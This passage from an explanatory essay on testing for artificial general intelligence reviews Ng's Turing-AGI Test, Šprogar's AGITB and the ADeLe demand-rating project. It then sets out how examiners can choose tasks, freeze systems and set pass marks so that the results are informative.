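These objections matter less if the aim is only to find out whether a system can do what people do. A list of human abilities is then the right one to use, even if the machine works quite differently. But such a list is poorly suited to finding new abilities. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics in 2025, so a later model that proved the Riemann hypothesis would score no higher in that subject.

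Burnell and colleagues are certain that AI systems will develop abilities that don't fit their list, and say that future versions of their framework will need ways to identify them. They leave out creativity as a separate faculty because judging the quality of creative work is so subjective, although they include related abilities such as flexible thinking. The framework therefore wouldn't directly measure what the Lovelace tests and the Einstein test were designed to find.

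### A judge who designs the work

Another approach fixes the procedure and leaves the tasks open. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (Ng, 2026) proposes the Turing-AGI Test, in which a judge designs several days of work that someone could do remotely on a computer. The judge might train the test-taker as a call-centre operator, then have them take calls and give them feedback. An AI system doesn't learn what the job is until the test begins, and it passes if it does the job as well as a skilled human.

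Ng's test, like Riedl's Lovelace 2.0 Test, relies on the judge being free to choose the task. Ng argues that developers tune their models to published test sets, at least indirectly, and that any fixed set covers only a small part of intelligence. Keeping the job secret makes narrow preparation harder. Comparing the AI with a skilled human also stops a sceptical judge from setting an impossible task, because the human would fail it too.

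Ng proposed the test but reported no results. Its main weakness is that one job is a very small sample. A system that could do 70% of remote jobs would have a 70% chance of passing. If it had to pass in five jobs chosen independently, its chance would fall to 17%. Ng doesn't say how many jobs or judges there should be.

Jobs also overlap in the abilities they require. Prunty and colleagues asked 410 employees in six occupational fields which mental abilities their work required, and found that the answers shared a common core. Passing tests in five similar office jobs is therefore weaker evidence of general intelligence than passing five independent tests. The judge should choose jobs that differ as much as possible, or draw them at random.

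Ng would be happy for developers to aim at his test, since a system that could pass it would be very valuable. That is sensible for a test of useful work. But if a developer had prepared a model for hundreds of common jobs, success at one of them would not show that the model could learn a job nobody had prepared it for.

### Untrained systems and raw signals

Šprogar's AGITB (Artificial General Intelligence Testbed) avoids the problem of training data by requiring a system to start with no knowledge. The system receives a stream of signals, each a row of zeros and ones, and has to predict the next one. A computer generates the signals at random, and they have no meaning outside the test, so the system can't memorise anything useful in advance.

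Under a rule borrowed from nerve cells, no position in the row can be 1 at two consecutive steps. If the pattern repeats every five steps, each position has 11 possible sequences, so ten positions allow 11^10, or about 26 billion, patterns. As inputs get larger, storing every pattern quickly becomes impossible.

To pass AGITB, a system must meet all 13 requirements, 12 of which a computer can check. Some are clearly relevant to general intelligence. For example, the system must learn patterns of different lengths, and what it has learned must help it after a disruption. Šprogar reports that no current AI system has met all the requirements.

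Several of the requirements describe how Šprogar thinks the brain works, rather than what an intelligent system can do. One requires that the system be unable to learn a signal in which a 1 repeats immediately. Another requires that it eventually lose the ability to adapt. A system that could learn signals with and without such repeats, and never lost the ability to adapt, would fail because it could do more than the requirements allow.

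Nobody has measured how people do either. Šprogar assumes that they pass because their brains seem to have the required properties. He concedes that an adult might appear to fail the first requirement, to begin with no expectations, so he appeals instead to the brain of a fetus before its first input. Language models fail this requirement because they are already trained, but their prior learning shouldn't count against them if an adult's doesn't.

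Šprogar regards AGITB's requirements as necessary for general intelligence but not sufficient. Even calling them necessary seems too strong. AGITB might be useful for studying how learning begins, but failing it is very weak evidence that a trained system can't handle unfamiliar work.

### Predicting success from a task's demands

ADeLe, a project by Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, rates what each test question demands on 18 scales. The scales are fixed but can be applied to any task. A language model rates each question using written descriptions of the levels, which run from 0 to 5 and above. In one question, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the model being tested has to say where Sally will look. This question might be rated level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. A model's ability on a scale is the level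 at which it gets half the questions right.

The researchers then trained a simple statistical program to predict from a question's ratings whether a given model would answer correctly. They scored the program by how often it gave a question the model got right a higher chance of success than one the model got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. The table shows the average scores across 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate models.

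| What was new to the program | Prediction score |
|---|---|
| Only the individual questions | 0.84 |
| The whole task | 0.81 |
| The whole benchmark | 0.75 |

Microsoft's figure of about 88% accuracy on unfamiliar tasks probably refers to this score and overstates the result. In the 2025 preprint, the program scored 0.88 when predicting GPT-4o's success on familiar tasks and 0.85 on new ones. Both scores are still good. A language model fine-tuned to predict success from the wording of the questions matched the program on familiar tasks but scored only 0.79 on new ones.

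The predictions got worse on new benchmarks mainly for the reasoning models, whose scores dropped by 0.05 to 0.11. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of very hard questions, since the best models still got many of the hardest ones right. The reasoning models are also the ones in which an evaluator would most want to detect a new ability.

ADeLe uses a language model to rate the questions that other language models answer. Some critics may object to this, but Prunty and colleagues think the problem is manageable because people wrote the descriptions and the model's ratings agree well with those of human experts. A harder problem is that what people consider demanding may not be what makes a task hard for a model. GPT-4, for example, did far better on common shift ciphers than on rare ones that take the same steps to decode. ADeLe has a scale for how unusual a question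 is, but its predictions in such cases would depend almost entirely on that scale.

The *ADELE technical blog* emphasises that the 18 scales are also a list people chose in advance. But ADeLe has an advantage over the other lists, because a new ability could show up as an error in its predictions. If a model kept succeeding at a kind of task where the program predicted failure, evaluators would have a reason to investigate. They would first have to rule out leaked answers, which could produce the same pattern.

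ADeLe doesn't specify what profile of abilities would make a system generally intelligent. An evaluator could use it to choose tasks that cover a wide range of demands, but would still need to set a pass mark.

### What an examiner can fix beforehand

Examiners can avoid much of the dilemma by announcing how they will choose the tasks, but choosing them only after the developers have frozen the system, so that developers can't train for the specific tasks. For Ng's test, the examiners could draw non-physical jobs at random from O*NET, a catalogue of hundreds of occupations and the tasks they involve. Developers could still prepare for everything in the catalogue, so some of the tasks should be kinds of work that the judges invent after the freeze.

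Freezing the system also helps examiners test abilities that nobody expected. If users notice a surprising ability in a model, examiners can write new tasks that require it and give them to the same frozen model. Only the results on the new tasks count as evidence. The enthusiast in the opening example, who picked one ability out of 100, would have to show on new tasks that it was not a fluke.

The examiners should also decide how to check that the tasks are new. They can keep the tasks private, have outsiders audit them, and compare the system's results on original and reworded versions. They can first give each task to a specialist program that needs little compute, and discard the tasks it solves. They have to do this before the system takes the test, or they will be tempted to discard the tasks that give unwelcome results.

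Test designers need to say who will take part in the human comparison, what tools and how much time participants will have, and how to count those who give up. How those people are counted can change the human baseline a great deal, as it did for ARC-AGI-3.

The number of attempts matters just as much, since a system that is usually wrong may still succeed once in many tries. If people get one attempt, the system should get one too, unless the test is meant to measure what the system can find with the help of a reliable checker.

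Finally, the examiners have to say what will count as failure. Suppose they draw 20 varied tasks and set a pass mark of 17. A general system that can do 95% of such tasks passes 98% of the time, while a narrower one that can do 60% passes only 1.6% of the time. If the probability that the system is general starts at 10%, a pass raises it to 87% and a failure lowers it to about 0.2%. Both results are informative, which was not true of the Einstein test.

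The pass mark means little if developers can keep trying. With five independent attempts at the whole test, the narrower system has an 8% chance of passing at least once, and a reported pass would raise the probability of generality only to 59%. The organisers should count every attempt, including any the developers don't want to publish. They should also agree beforehand on which faults, such as a broken task or a lost connection, justify a retest, and have someone who hasn't seen the score decide whether one is allowed.
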